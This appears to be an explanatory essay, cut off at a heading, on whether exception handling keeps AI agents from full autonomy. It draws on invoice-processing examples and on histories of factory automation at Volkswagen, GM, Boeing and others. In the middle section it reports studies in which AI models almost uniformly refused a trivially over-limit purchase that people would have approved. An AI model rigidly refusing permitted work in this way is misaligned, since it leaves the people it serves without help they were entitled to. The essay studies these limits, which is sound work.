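# Exception handling and the limits of fully autonomous AI agents

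## What an exception is and what the claim says

In organised work, exception handling means dealing with cases the normal procedure does not cover. A payroll office has a procedure for paying staff every month, but it also needs a way to handle an employee who moved abroad mid-month, and often relies on an experienced clerk to do it. Sociologists, software engineers and factory planners have studied exception handling for decades. It now comes up often in discussions of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a database or an email account, and acting on the results.

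The usual argument is that automated systems do routine work well but fail on cases their designers did not foresee. On this view, exceptions keep agents from full autonomy, in which the system finishes every case, exceptions included, with no person on call. People made the same argument about factories long before agents existed, often citing Volkswagen's Hall 54, a car-assembly hall that the company equipped with robots on an unusual scale in the 1980s. The argument is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because "exception" and "fail" can each mean several things.

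### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 supplier invoices a month. It compares each invoice with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the goods receipt (what arrived), and pays if all three agree. They agree in 9,500 cases, which are the routine cases the procedure exists for.

Another 480 invoices deviate in known ways. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in simulated workplaces, includes a typical case, familiar to any accounts department. The agent has six invoices to match. When it first opens one goods receipt, the test corrects that receipt for rejected units, so an invoice that would have matched now bills for more than the company accepted.

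The last 20 deviate in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a supplier might have split into two companies that both bill for the same delivery, each under a contract it believes it inherited. So exceptions make up 5% of all cases, which is the exception rate, and unforeseen exceptions make up 0.2%.

Not every problem with an invoice is an exception. An error is a routine case done wrongly, as when the agent reads $1,540 as $1,450 on an ordinary bill. A fault is a broken part, such as a ledger server that is down. A hard case is difficult but still covered by the rules, such as an invoice with 300 lines in three currencies, every line covered by the contract. These categories overlap in practice, since a server that fails halfway through a payment can leave a situation no procedure covers. The distinction still matters, because errors and hard cases offer a rival explanation of why agents need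 people. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. That score does not separate exceptions from other cases, and an agent that misses over two-fifths of those criteria would need supervision even if exceptions never occurred.

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, defined exceptions as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. This suited their study of what a hundred order processors at a large electronics manufacturer did alongside a supposedly semi-automatic system. But this definition makes "exceptions require people" true by definition. It also counts routine work as exceptional. The firm took about 100,000 orders a year, and every one needed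 some manual step, if only because a person had to pick the production week. Defining an exception instead as a case the normal procedure does not cover leaves open who or what can resolve it.

### Noticing, diagnosing, resolving

To handle an exception, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and respond sensibly. It can have one of these abilities without the others. Klein and Dellarocas, in *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems*, built software around this sequence in the 1990s. They treated an exception as a violation of any assumption, stated or unstated, that the work depends on. Small scripts called sentinels checked for known signs of trouble, such as a task running late. The system then matched the symptoms to one of about 100 diagnoses and picked from about 300 strategies for fixing the problem. The sentinels could only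 check for patterns that someone had already catalogued, so an unforeseen exception might never reach the diagnosis step.

An agent can fail to notice an exception even when the evidence is in plain view. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent processes an invoice for $45,000. Its written procedure predates a policy that requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The supplier's record is flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order lists procurement approval as pending. The agent retrieves both records, sees an approved supplier with a low risk rating, and continues, because the procedure doesn't include checking the flag or the approval status. The exception would have been easy to resolve by sending the invoice to procurement.

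The result is a silent failure, in which the system delivers wrong output without signalling a problem. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a similar near miss in a reconciliation of nine invoices. Three mistakes in reading the documents would have produced tables with the right columns but some important fields empty. A second layer of checking agents caught the mistakes.

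In the invoice example, if a person needs 15 minutes per exception, handling all 500 takes 125 hours a month. If the agent resolves the 480 known exceptions and passes on the other 20, the person spends only five hours. But those 20 are not marked in advance, so the agent has to identify them. If it cannot, either a person has to glance at all 10,000 invoices, which takes about 167 hours at a minute each, or the company accepts that 20 cases a month may go wrong without anyone knowing.

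### What software does, and what agents do instead

When an ordinary program meets a condition it can't handle, such as a division by zero or a missing file, it stops and passes control to a handler, which is code that a programmer wrote in advance for that kind of condition. Workflow systems, which route tasks around an office, apply the same idea to business processes. *Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, sorts the events such systems can detect into five groups: a task fails, a deadline passes, a person or a piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the process breaks a constraint. For each, the designer chooses what happens to the task, what happens to the rest of the case, and whether to undo the effects, compensate for them or do nothing. As the paper points out, all of this works only for types of exception that somebody expected.

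For everything else, the standard response is to stop. Mistral AI, a French AI company, advises developers on its workflow platform to let unexpected errors through to the platform, which records them, retries, and marks the run as failed if the retries run out. This is crude, but somebody can find the failed run later.

Foreseeing a kind of exception doesn't guarantee that it will be handled correctly either. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) covers 198 user-reported failures in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Wrong handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures. In some cases, a programmer had anticipated the error but left the handler empty or unfinished, with a comment like "TODO".

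An AI agent can act on a case nobody wrote a handler for. Faced with the two halves of the split supplier, it might check the company register, email both parties and hold the payment, or it might pay both and file a note explaining why. This ability to improvise makes agents more promising than older automation here, but it also means that a case that would once have visibly stopped the process may now be handled wrongly without anyone noticing.

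In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception in agents' work, including the agent's own mistakes, such as invented facts. They argue that conventional handlers suit agents badly because a handler catches the step that failed, while the cause may lie in the agent's earlier reasoning. For example, a database query may fail because the agent's plan was bad, in which case retrying the query will not help.

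Designers disagree about how much to let agents improvise. The invoice agent in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI for small and medium-sized companies, flags mismatches, drafts a note on each exception and prepares a proposal for booking or approval. It may not change supplier records or release payments above a threshold. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that either resolves invoice exceptions by itself or works with other agents to offer the user options based on past actions. Both papers describe designs, so they don't show which works better, but the second shows that some builders no longer send every exception to a person.

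### How many exceptions, and of what sort

Jobs differ greatly in the exceptions they produce. The standard way of describing the difference comes from "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations" (1967), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow compared kinds of work by how many exceptions arise and how far known methods can solve them. *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, calls these two dimensions variability and analyzability.

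How often exceptions arise and how analyzable they are can vary independently. A firm that builds heavy machinery to order meets something new in almost every contract, but its engineers mostly solve it with calculations they learned as students. A maker of specialty glass may meet few exceptions but have only an experienced worker's feel for the material to help resolve them. In the invoice example, the 480 known deviations are analyzable almost by definition. Some of the other 20 may be too, once somebody has noticed them.

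A high exception rate does not by itself mean that a job will still need people. An agent could cope with a job full of exceptions if methods it knew could handle them all. Even one case a month that no known method can handle might justify keeping a person on call, if the case is expensive and the person is better at it.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Exceptions keep arriving in any open setting, meaning one where outsiders and changing circumstances affect the work.
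2. Automated systems handle exceptions worse than routine cases.
3. The resulting failures cost enough to matter.
4. People handle exceptions better than the systems do.

The conclusion is that people must stay on call.

**Exceptions keep arriving.** There are decent theoretical reasons to believe this. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) connects it to the economics of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible state of the world, but cost and the limits of human foresight prevent anyone from writing one. Strong and Miller add that an organisation changes while the rules inside its computers do not, which produces cases that did not exist when the system was built. The premise would be refuted by a long record from an open setting in which new kinds of exception stop appearing while the business around it keeps changing.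 A year without new kinds would not be enough, since some may not have turned up yet, and statisticians have ways of estimating how many.

**Systems handle exceptions worse than routine cases.** Finding that an agent succeeds equally often on exceptions and on routine cases of equal difficulty would refute this. Matching for difficulty matters because exceptions tend to be harder than average, and a gap that disappears after matching points to a problem with hard cases in general. If agents fail just as often on routine work, people will still have to watch them, but not because of exceptions.

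**The failures cost enough.** Say *n* exceptions arrive each month. The agent mishandles a share *a* of them and a person would mishandle a share *h*. Each mishandled case costs *L* on average, and keeping a person on call costs *C*. On cost alone, the person is worth having only if

*n*(*a* − *h*)*L* > *C*.

If an agent gets half of the 20 unforeseen invoices wrong and a person gets a tenth wrong, the person prevents eight mistakes. At a standby cost of $4,000 a month, the average mistake then has to cost more than $500 to justify keeping the person available. A company that loses only $200 per mistake would do better to accept the losses, and records showing this across many deployments would refute the premise. But averages are a poor guide when one fraudulent invoice for $2 million can outweigh ten years of small ones. The formula also assumes that the case reaches the person in time,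 which again depends on the exception being noticed.

People handle exceptions better than AI models do. DiSorbo and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to 303 people and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. In one dilemma, a friend has asked for flour that costs no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Among the people, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models almost uniformly refused. People's decisions also depended on the size of the breach. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it.

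This is real evidence of rigidity in those models, but the experiment measures only how far they depart from human judgement, so we cannot tell from it who is right when the two differ. It is hard to side with the models about the flour, but many finance directors would side with them about a spending limit in accounts payable. A fair test would give people and agents the same exceptions and score both against an outcome that neither helped define. If people did no better, the premise would fail. Strong and Miller give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They warn that manual handling can introduce new errors, and at the manufacturer they studied, 8% of orders, about 8,000 a year, still had an uncaught exception after specialists had handled them. However, they had no machine to compare the specialists with.

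### Permanent or temporary

A limit on AI agents can be real but temporary, gone in three years because of better models, more training or better-written procedures, while a permanent limit would remain however good the model became. People arguing about exceptions often treat a temporary limit as permanent, usually by relying on the first premise, which has the best claim to permanence because it is about the world rather than any particular machine.

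The incompleteness of contracts limits what people can write down beforehand, but not what a capable agent can work out when an unusual case arises. Exceptions could keep arriving forever without people being needed, if agents became as good as people at noticing and resolving them. Training has already narrowed some of the gap between models and people. When DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on just 50 examples of people explaining their decisions, the models moved closer to human judgement, including in scenarios unrelated to the training examples.

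Knowledge that never reaches the machine is more likely to be a permanent limit. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, official policy treated all customers equally, but the order processors knew from experience which ones to move up the queue. Nobody had written that list down, though somebody could have. A company may have reasons to keep such things unwritten.

A company may also keep people on call to retain human authority over decisions, rather than to handle exceptions. The design in *The Integrator Advantage* leaves finance employees accountable for posting and payment, and a company might want that even if its agent never made a mistake.

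## Case histories of factory automation that was withdrawn

The oldest evidence that exceptions keep machines dependent on people comes from car factories. In the 1980s several manufacturers tried to automate final assembly, the stage at which the engine, fuel lines, battery and hundreds of smaller parts go into a painted body. They later abandoned much of this automation. Tesla and Boeing had similar trouble in the 2010s.

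In most of the famous cases of withdrawn factory automation, either other problems mattered more than exceptions or nobody recorded enough to tell. A factory should be easy to automate, because the company chooses the product, the parts and the order of work, and no outsider makes odd requests. If exceptions defeated automation even there, an agent paying invoices from hundreds of outside firms should have a harder time, but that inference only works for cases where exceptions were the main problem.

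### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen opened Hall 54 at its main plant in Wolfsburg in 1983. It aimed to automate 25% of final assembly there, when the worldwide average was less than 5%, and regarded that as a start. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler, 2014), a history of the project, traces the decision partly to the company's beliefs about Japan. A delegation had gone there at the start of the decade, and the staff magazine reported "massive" use of robots. In 1981 the head of financial planning in Wolfsburg argued that automation had made the Japanese so productive that Volkswagen had to catch up. This was wrong at least about Toyota, whose assembly work was still largely manual, according to Jürgens's *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, which compares Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen over a century.

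A central computer ran the new Hall 54. Its machines tightened screws, put on V-belts, slid fuel lines into the body, and bent and fitted brake lines. They also mounted the exhaust, battery, tank, engine and gearbox, put in the spare wheel and closed the tailgate. Jürgens puts robots at only about 2.5% of the automation equipment, although people remember the hall for them. The automated zone relied on long rows of transfer machines, which are linked stations, each built for one operation, with the workpiece moving automatically between them.

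The staff magazine predicted that the system would work without errors and monitor itself. In practice, Heßler writes, the lines stopped constantly. One production engineer said that the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and often it didn't. The body shop had to join panels without twist, and the bolts that would later hold the mechanical units had to be positioned exactly as drawn.

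Heßler gives the example of a badly threaded screw. The machine couldn't reject the screw beforehand, so it drove it in. An automatic check on the tightening then sent a fault message to the computer, a red lamp came on and the process stopped. Somebody had to come over, find the fault and fix it. A worker fitting the same screw by hand would probably have noticed the bad thread, thrown it away and taken another screw.

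A line of linked machines can stop often even if each machine is reliable. In a made-up example, every car goes through 500 automatic operations, and each operation fails once in 10,000 attempts. About 5% of cars will then stop the line. At one car a minute, that means a stop every 20 minutes of running time. If each stop takes five minutes to clear, the line loses a fifth of its working time.

Volkswagen employed 85 line controllers, each with a year and a half of extra training, to diagnose faults, and 130 maintenance workers to service and repair the machines. Another 60 people had the simplest job in the hall, putting parts into the machines. Even with these jobs and the stoppages, 4,000 people now did work that had previously taken 5,000. But according to Jürgens, the project missed its targets for productivity and cost.

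A badly threaded screw is a familiar exception. The designers had built a monitor to catch faulty screw joints, and it worked, so the failure was not silent. The machines could detect the problem but could not diagnose or resolve it. The designers seem to have misjudged how often it would happen. Many of the stoppages also came from imprecise routine work and could be cured without any judgement, by making the parts more accurately in the press and body shops.

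Heßler attributes the stoppages to a kind of knowledge that the machines lacked. She draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, things we can do without being able to say how, and on the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins distinguished bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, which engineers could in principle turn into rules, from social knowledge that people pick up only by living among others. In her view, Hall 54 needed something different from both, the ability to decide from working experience whether a screw is usable, what caused a fault and how to fix it. On her account this limit was at least partly temporary, because it applied to the robots of the 1980s, which followed fixed instructions, and engineers have since had some success with robots that detect deviations and learn from them.

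She acknowledges that she worked mostly from published material, including Volkswagen's staff magazine, because the company closes its files for 30 years. The article has no count of stoppages by cause, so we can't say what share needed experienced judgement rather than a better supplier of screws.

Jürgens argues instead that the main weakness was how badly the machines coped with new variants of the car. Volkswagen had planned for exceptions. Most cars went through the automated zone, which could handle a limited range of models and options, while special vehicles went to a separate line where people did most of the assembly. This arrangement works as long as there are few special cars. But the planners underestimated how quickly models and optional equipment would multiply, and within a few years Volkswagen had to restructure the hall.

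A new variant is an unusual exception because the company creates it and knows about it well before the first one reaches the line. But the planners who bought the machines years earlier did not anticipate it, much as the order-processing system that Strong and Miller studied was not designed for later changes in the business. If Jürgens is right, Hall 54 supports the premise that exceptions keep arriving, though for a more mundane reason than the usual account suggests.

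Volkswagen dropped the concept in 1997. It dissolved the automated zone and set up parallel lines, each equipped to build every variant. The number of robots rose because they replaced the transfer machines, although the story is usually told as one of people taking work back from robots. The workforce did not shrink. About 33% of assembly was automated after the change, compared with 25% in the original plan, and Heßler heard on a factory tour in 2014 that the share was about 30%.

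Volkswagen withdrew a layout and a type of machine from Hall 54, which barely counts as a rollback if that means returning work to people or to simpler machines. Jürgens's explanation fits this outcome better than Heßler's, because more adaptable equipment and a simpler layout solved the company's problem without giving any machine a worker's judgement. Heßler's explanation still accounts better for the daily stoppages, and perhaps for why about two-thirds of assembly stayed manual.

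### General Motors at Hamtramck

General Motors saw Japan in much the same way and had far more money. The management writer James Womack, quoted by WardsAuto, recalls that for much of the 1980s American carmakers thought the Japanese were winning through cheaper labour and more robots. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, set out to catch up through automation. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of the programme at $40–45 billion, and Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) puts it at twice that over ten years. Both figures need caution, because in 1986 GM's finance chief said the company had spent $45 billion on its whole automotive business since 1980, and automation can only have been part of that.

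GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985. GM spent $500 million on it and installed 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. That September, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the plant would probably employ fewer people than GM had first promised, because of the robots.

The plant had serious problems from the start. Technicians halted the lines for hours to debug software, and computers sent out wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005), which draws on a book by the car analyst Maryann Keller. Lean Blog reproduces a passage from Ingrassia and White's *Comeback* (1994) in which carts veered off course and robots fitted Buick Riviera bumpers to Cadillac Sevilles. A year after opening, the plant was still running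 at half its capacity, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*, a page based partly on a 1991 article in *The Economist*. The same page reports that the monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so adjustments to the robots came too late, a problem that anyone designing alerts for an AI agent might recognise.

The best-known story about Hamtramck is that its robots painted each other instead of the cars. IndustryWeek credits it to Keller's 1989 book *Rude Awakening*, and the citations go back no further. The Christian Science Monitor's November 1986 report, *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, discusses software and driverless carts at length but doesn't mention paint. In the 1991 account the robots spray paint everywhere, and in *Comeback* they spray each other. The WardsAuto columnist, who had written about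 GM's robots at the time, repeated the story around 1999 without giving a source. In a comment under Lean Blog's post, an engineer who says he worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s wonders whether the story is an urban legend. He writes that some spray may have landed on neighbouring robots, but that people imagine a gunfight.

If *Comeback* is right that GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for respraying, something did go wrong with the painting. The comic version of the story may rest on one or two tellings. Even if it is accurate, it is weak support for the claim about exceptions, because painting the car in front of it is a paint robot's most routine task, and the designers knew the plant would have to tell a Riviera from a Seville. The software trouble may have included situations that nobody had foreseen, but none of these accounts describes one.

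GM also had a design that might have handled exceptions well. For its next family cars, code-named GM10, it planned to replace the assembly line with driverless carriers that moved each car body between work stations. A car with a problem could wait at a station or go back to a repair bay without holding up the rest. The Christian Science Monitor reports that GM abandoned the plan because the computers and carriers still had too many bugs and the cars would have been late. GM went back to a conventional line. The system failed in routine operation before GM could properly test how it handled exceptions.

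Haste explains a lot of this. According to *Comeback*, the Toyota adviser Susumu Uchikawa had warned GM that it was overloading a new plant with untested automation and a new workforce at the same time. The University of Texas at Austin's *Ford's Approach* makes the similar criticism that managers and workers had too little time to master the equipment. GM's most productive American plant in 1986 was a fairly low-tech one in California that it ran jointly with Toyota. The plant also used Toyota's methods, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against the idea that GM's main problem was too few robots.

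The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled in IndustryWeek that simply removing the "unproved and misapplied technology" improved output. Defects per vehicle fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991, which Tibbitts attributed mainly to involving employees. By about 2001, however, the plant had more than 1,100 robots, according to Automotive Design & Production's *GM Detroit-Hamtramck Slow Start but Gaining Speed*. That was over four times the number reported at the opening, if the two counts cover the same kinds of machine. The labour needed to build a car fell from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4 in 2001, which GM attributed to a production system built around its workers, with robots to help them.

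Workers at GM also made mistakes in handling variety, and before they had aids for choosing parts, their error rate was one that few managers would accept from a robot. The same article reports that building three models on one line created a constant risk of wrong parts, so GM added devices such as light curtains and lighted buttons to make sure that workers picked the right ones. Across the 133 operations where it did this, mistakes fell from 382 per thousand vehicles to 0.024.

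The plant is now called Factory Zero (Hoodline, *Robots Roll Into GM's Factory Zero as Laid-Off Detroit Workers Boil*, 2026), and automation is still advancing there. Weber (2026) reports in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* that GM recently brought in collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Hoodline puts the number at about 50, in trim and assembly, which many planners tried and failed to automate in the 1980s.

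### Fiat at Cassino and Toyota at Tahara

Fiat's highly automated plant at Cassino ran into trouble in the same decade. According to Heßler's brief account, the tasks in final assembly were too complex, the machines stood still for too long, and productivity and quality were lower than Fiat had expected. The case clearly resembles Hall 54, but the stoppages could have come from bad parts, bad software or unforeseen events. Heßler says that historians have yet to compare such cases properly using company and union archives.

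In the late 1980s Toyota was short of workers, and the public was increasingly critical of conditions in Japanese factories. Jürgens describes how the company tried two remedies at once, in something close to an experiment. It automated assembly comprehensively at Tahara, and it redesigned the work at its new Kyushu plant to make the jobs easier. Toyota soon judged Tahara a failure and dismantled the automation, but considered Kyushu a success.

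The two plants differed in more than their machines, and Jürgens doesn't describe what went wrong on the floor at Tahara, so this comparison doesn't settle whether machines or people did the work better. The motive for automating also matters, since a company that automates because it can't recruit workers will lose interest once it finds another way to attract them, even if the machines run reasonably well.

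Toyota's older practices may be more instructive than the Tahara line. Its early automation was mostly cheap changes to existing machines, such as switches that shut a machine off when something went wrong. These were meant to free workers from watching one machine all day, so the company never depended on the machine to fix the problem. When Toyota opened a new assembly hall at its Takaoka plant in 2018, as a model for the future, it installed only one robot. The line can handle several car models because of how Toyota organises the work.

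### Tesla's Model 3 and Boeing's 777

Tesla is now the most readily cited case, but it has the least useful detail. The company tried to build its Model 3 sedan with highly automated lines for both cars and batteries, and the attempt held back early production in 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* covers this in one sentence, as a parallel to Boeing. That sentence doesn't distinguish exceptions from bad planning or inadequate machines, so the case is weak evidence.

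According to Jürgens, Tesla has since kept the number of hardware variants low and used software to differentiate its cars. It also casts large sections of the underbody in one piece, replacing hundreds of parts that would need welding. Jürgens expects the smaller variety to make further automation easier, but doubts some of the grander forecasts. This complicates the claim about exceptions, because a manufacturer can partly choose its exception rate by selling fewer variants, which gives its machines fewer unusual cases to handle. Volkswagen let its variants multiply until its machines could not handle them.

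Boeing's is the best documented of the recent cases. Mechanics used to assemble the fuselage panels of the 777, a large twin-engine airliner, with hand-held tools, installing about 50,000 to 60,000 rivets and other fasteners per aircraft. In 2015 Boeing introduced robots that worked in pairs, one outside the panel and one inside, to drill the holes and install the fasteners. It had trouble synchronising the two sides. Jason Clark, a Boeing vice president, said that the project "took years off my life". A 2016 *Seattle Times* report, summarised by the *Los Angeles Times*, described heavy overtime and jobs that workers had to finish after the aircraft had left the factory.

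In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft fuselage with a simpler system called flex tracks. Mechanics attach a flexible rail to the outside of the fuselage, a computer-controlled drill moves along it making the holes, and the mechanics then insert the fasteners by hand. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that this was more reliable and needed "less work by hand and less rework" than the robots had. The robots had therefore created more manual work than a system designed to include it. Boeing planned no change in total staffing on the 777.

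Boeing's *777 Quality Information* page disputes that the company abandoned automation. Boeing still uses robots on the middle section of the fuselage and to build the wings of the newer 777X, and says they perform to specification. The page is meant to reassure people about the aircraft's safety, so it is unlikely to dwell on failures. Boeing doesn't explain why robots remained in the middle of the fuselage but not at the front and back. The difference is still useful evidence, because it is hard to see why a general inability to handle exceptions would make robots fail in only some sections.

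The two robots had to stay synchronized for every hole, which was the core of the routine task. Neither account describes an unusual case that they couldn't handle. Boeing had also introduced the robots on an aircraft that it had been building by other means since the 1990s. Clark said that the company had learned "how to design for automation", which suggests that the aircraft's design was part of the problem. Boeing also replaced some of the rivets with fasteners that were easier for both people and machines to install.

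### The failures by cause

The table sorts the six cases by the causes the sources report. A dash means the sources report no evidence for that cause, though it may still have been present.

| Case | Unforeseen exceptions | Frequent known deviations | Poor routine precision | Product variety | Rushed introduction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, Hall 54 | – | Badly threaded screws | Parts out of tolerance | Models and options multiplied | – | Missed cost targets |
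| GM, Hamtramck | Possible, among the software faults | – | Misdirected paint, straying carts | Bumpers on the wrong model | Untested machines and a new workforce | High spending for low output |
| Fiat, Cassino | – | Possible, among the stoppages | Possible, given the low quality | – | – | Productivity below expectations |
| Toyota, Tahara | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tesla, Model 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
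| Boeing, 777 | – | – | Robots out of step | – | Possible, given the trouble at launch | Overtime and rework |

The machines at Boeing and Hamtramck had trouble with ordinary work, so Boeing's case doesn't fit the claim and Hamtramck's mostly doesn't. Hall 54 fits if "exceptions" includes common deviations that the designers knew about and variants that arrived faster than they had planned for. It doesn't clearly support the more dramatic version of the claim, that machines fail on cases nobody foresaw. Cassino, Tahara and Tesla can't be used as evidence for or against the claim until somebody documents what happened on the factory floor.

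Unforeseen exceptions may have mattered in these cases even if the first column looks empty. When a line stops because of something nobody had imagined, a history written 20 years later may mention only a stoppage or a software glitch. Settling the question would take maintenance logs sorted by cause. Without them, the cases don't show that unforeseen exceptions mattered, although people usually cite them as if they did.

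The cost column also overlaps with the others. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several American carmakers, told the Tuck School that highly automated plants replaced ordinary workers with much more expensive technicians. Some of those technicians are needed because machines stop. Hall 54 in effect paid its 85 line controllers to be on call, and a higher rate of known deviations would have raised that cost. Exceptions can therefore make automation uneconomic without a dramatic failure, but so can ordinary wear, programming and the purchase price of the machines. Womack told WardsAuto that capital, maintenance and programming would cost far more than an automated plant saved in labour, an argument that doesn't depend on exceptions.

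A bigger problem with relying on cases like these is that they are the ones that became famous. The Spanish king and queen and the president of Italy toured Hall 54 while it was a symbol of progress, so its troubles were bound to attract attention, and engineers were soon calling it "Hölle 54", or Hell 54. Journalists have much less to write about when a line works. Some failures must also have gone unreported, since carmakers usually keep their productivity figures secret. We therefore can't infer from six well-known disappointments how often automation fails, or whether exceptions are a more common cause than others.

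Jürgens describes one of the quieter successes. In 1951 Ford began making six-cylinder engines at a new plant in Cleveland, Ohio, where the line for engine blocks was nearly 400 metres long and carried out hundreds of different operations. The line made a standard part in large numbers, with little of the variety that later caused problems in Hall 54, but it still needed one supervisor and two maintenance workers, who changed worn tools and made repairs.

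## Plant surveys and shop-floor studies

Surveys of many plants are less biased evidence than famous failures because they also include places where automation worked. In car manufacturing, they show that companies automated nearly all the work in some departments and very little in others, often on the same site. Those departments share an owner and management, so comparing them is a fairer test of what stops automation than comparing one company's failure with another's success.

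### Welding and assembly in the same plants

The International Assembly Plant Study, sponsored by a research programme at MIT, collected data from 70 car plants in 1989 and from 88 in 1993/94. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) compares the answers of the 43 plants that took part both times. For body shops, the study measured the share of welds that machines made, and for paint shops mainly the share of the surface that machines painted. For final assembly, it estimated how much labour each automated task would otherwise have needed, as a share of all the labour in the department, so a plant could not raise its score much by automating a trivial task.

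Between the two rounds, automation rose from 63% to 69% in welding, from 36% to 39% in painting, and from 1% to 2% in assembly. The average plant had automated only six assembly steps, although assembly employed about 60% of production workers. Carmakers were still buying robots. A plant building 250,000 cars a year would have gone from 144 robots to 231, most of them in the body shop, where they often replaced older single-purpose machines.

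Jürgens gives levels by department from three other sources.

| Share automated | Machining | Press shop | Body shop | Paint shop | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese carmakers, 1993 | 93% | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | – | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average US plant, 1989 | – | – | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The Japanese figures cover only the most automated lines at nine companies. Some carmakers measure assembly automation by counting production steps, while others count the time a car spends in automated stations, so Volkswagen's 33% can't be compared directly with the 2% in the plant study. But assembly is the least automated stage in every row, usually by a wide margin.

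Assembly has also remained the least automated stage. Volkswagen's body shop at Wolfsburg later passed 90% automation, and its press and paint shops came close to full automation in the 1990s. Assembly there reached about 30% in the same decade and has stayed near that level, an apparent limit that Jürgens calls an invisible barrier. *Automation, digitalization, and changes in occupational structures in the automobile industry* (Krzywdzinski, 2020) found a similar split in 439 trade-press articles. Most European, American and Japanese body shops reached 90–100% in the 1990s and stayed there. Japanese and American companies reduced assembly automation during the same years, and reported automation in Toyota's assembly areas was below 10% in the 2010s.

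Automation saved labour in the departments where it spread. MacDuffie and Pil found that plants with more automated body and paint shops needed clearly less labour. Fully automating assembly steps brought no such gain, because the equipment was expensive and maintaining it often took as much labour as it saved. Figures that Jürgens collected for Ford show a similar pattern over a longer period. Between 1926 and 2008, the labour needed to make an engine fell from 16 hours to 4.3, while body work and final assembly together fell only from 33 hours to 24.3. Outsourcing and changes in the cars affect such comparisons, so the fall in engine labour can't all be attributed to automation.

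Even a highly automated body shop has many workers. In the part of Wolfsburg's body shop that made the Golf, two-thirds of the jobs in 2015 involved feeding, monitoring or maintaining machines. About a third of those jobs were simple, such as loading parts. An automation figure of 90% means that machines make 90% of the welds, which is far from full autonomy. Automation has succeeded in the body shop, but companies still keep people on call there.

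### Equipment that plants took out

On their visits, MacDuffie and Pil saw plants in every part of the world removing automation that was unreliable, underused or too complicated. Plants took out machines for placing and bolting wheels in assembly, and for fitting and welding doors in the body shop. Some plants worked overtime, or even a third shift, because some of their equipment had failure rates as high as 30%. That is the highest rate the researchers saw, not an average, and they don't break the failures down by cause. They blame poor equipment design and inexperience with preventive maintenance, and say machines could do the wheel and door jobs.

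Other removals were unrelated to breakdowns. Some plants had crowded so many robots into a small space that the robots got in each other's way and stood idle for much of each cycle. Plants also scrapped driverless carts because they needed too much empty floor. Removing surplus robots could raise the output of those that remained, and the removals barely changed the study's automation scores.

The broadest count of cutbacks comes from a German survey. In autumn 1999, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research wrote to 9,823 makers of capital goods, such as machinery, and 1,442 replied. Lay and Schirrmeister (2001), in *Is High Automation a Dead End?*, report that 35% of the companies with experience of highly automated systems had removed some or all of the equipment, or planned to. Assembly again did badly, with a share of 36% for automated assembly stations, compared with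 23% for highly automated processing machines.

The survey also asked why, and companies could give more than one reason. The most common were smaller production batches (65%), the need to adjust capacity as demand rose and fell (57%), the size of the investment (41%) and the need to switch between products (39%). In addition, 38% wanted equipment that was available more of the time. The survey had no category for unforeseen events, so any stoppages they caused would probably fall under this last reason. Exceptions may account for some of that 38%, but so may worn bearings and bad software.

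Companies that had reduced automation rejected 4.1% of their output, compared with 5.1% at companies that had kept it and 6.5% at companies that had never had it. Among users of automated assembly stations, those that had cut back delivered 90.9% of orders on time, compared with 86.8% for those that hadn't. Value added per employee was slightly lower at companies that had cut back, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 54 companies in the comparison of reject rates had cut back. The survey also compares different companies rather than the same ones before and after, so those that cut back may have been better run to begin with.

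The share of German companies with automated assembly systems still rose from 5% to 14% over the decade to 1999, so these numbers should not be read as a general retreat. Many companies were installing such systems while others were removing them, so the famous failures and the sales figures for robots each give an incomplete account.

### How engineers removed variation

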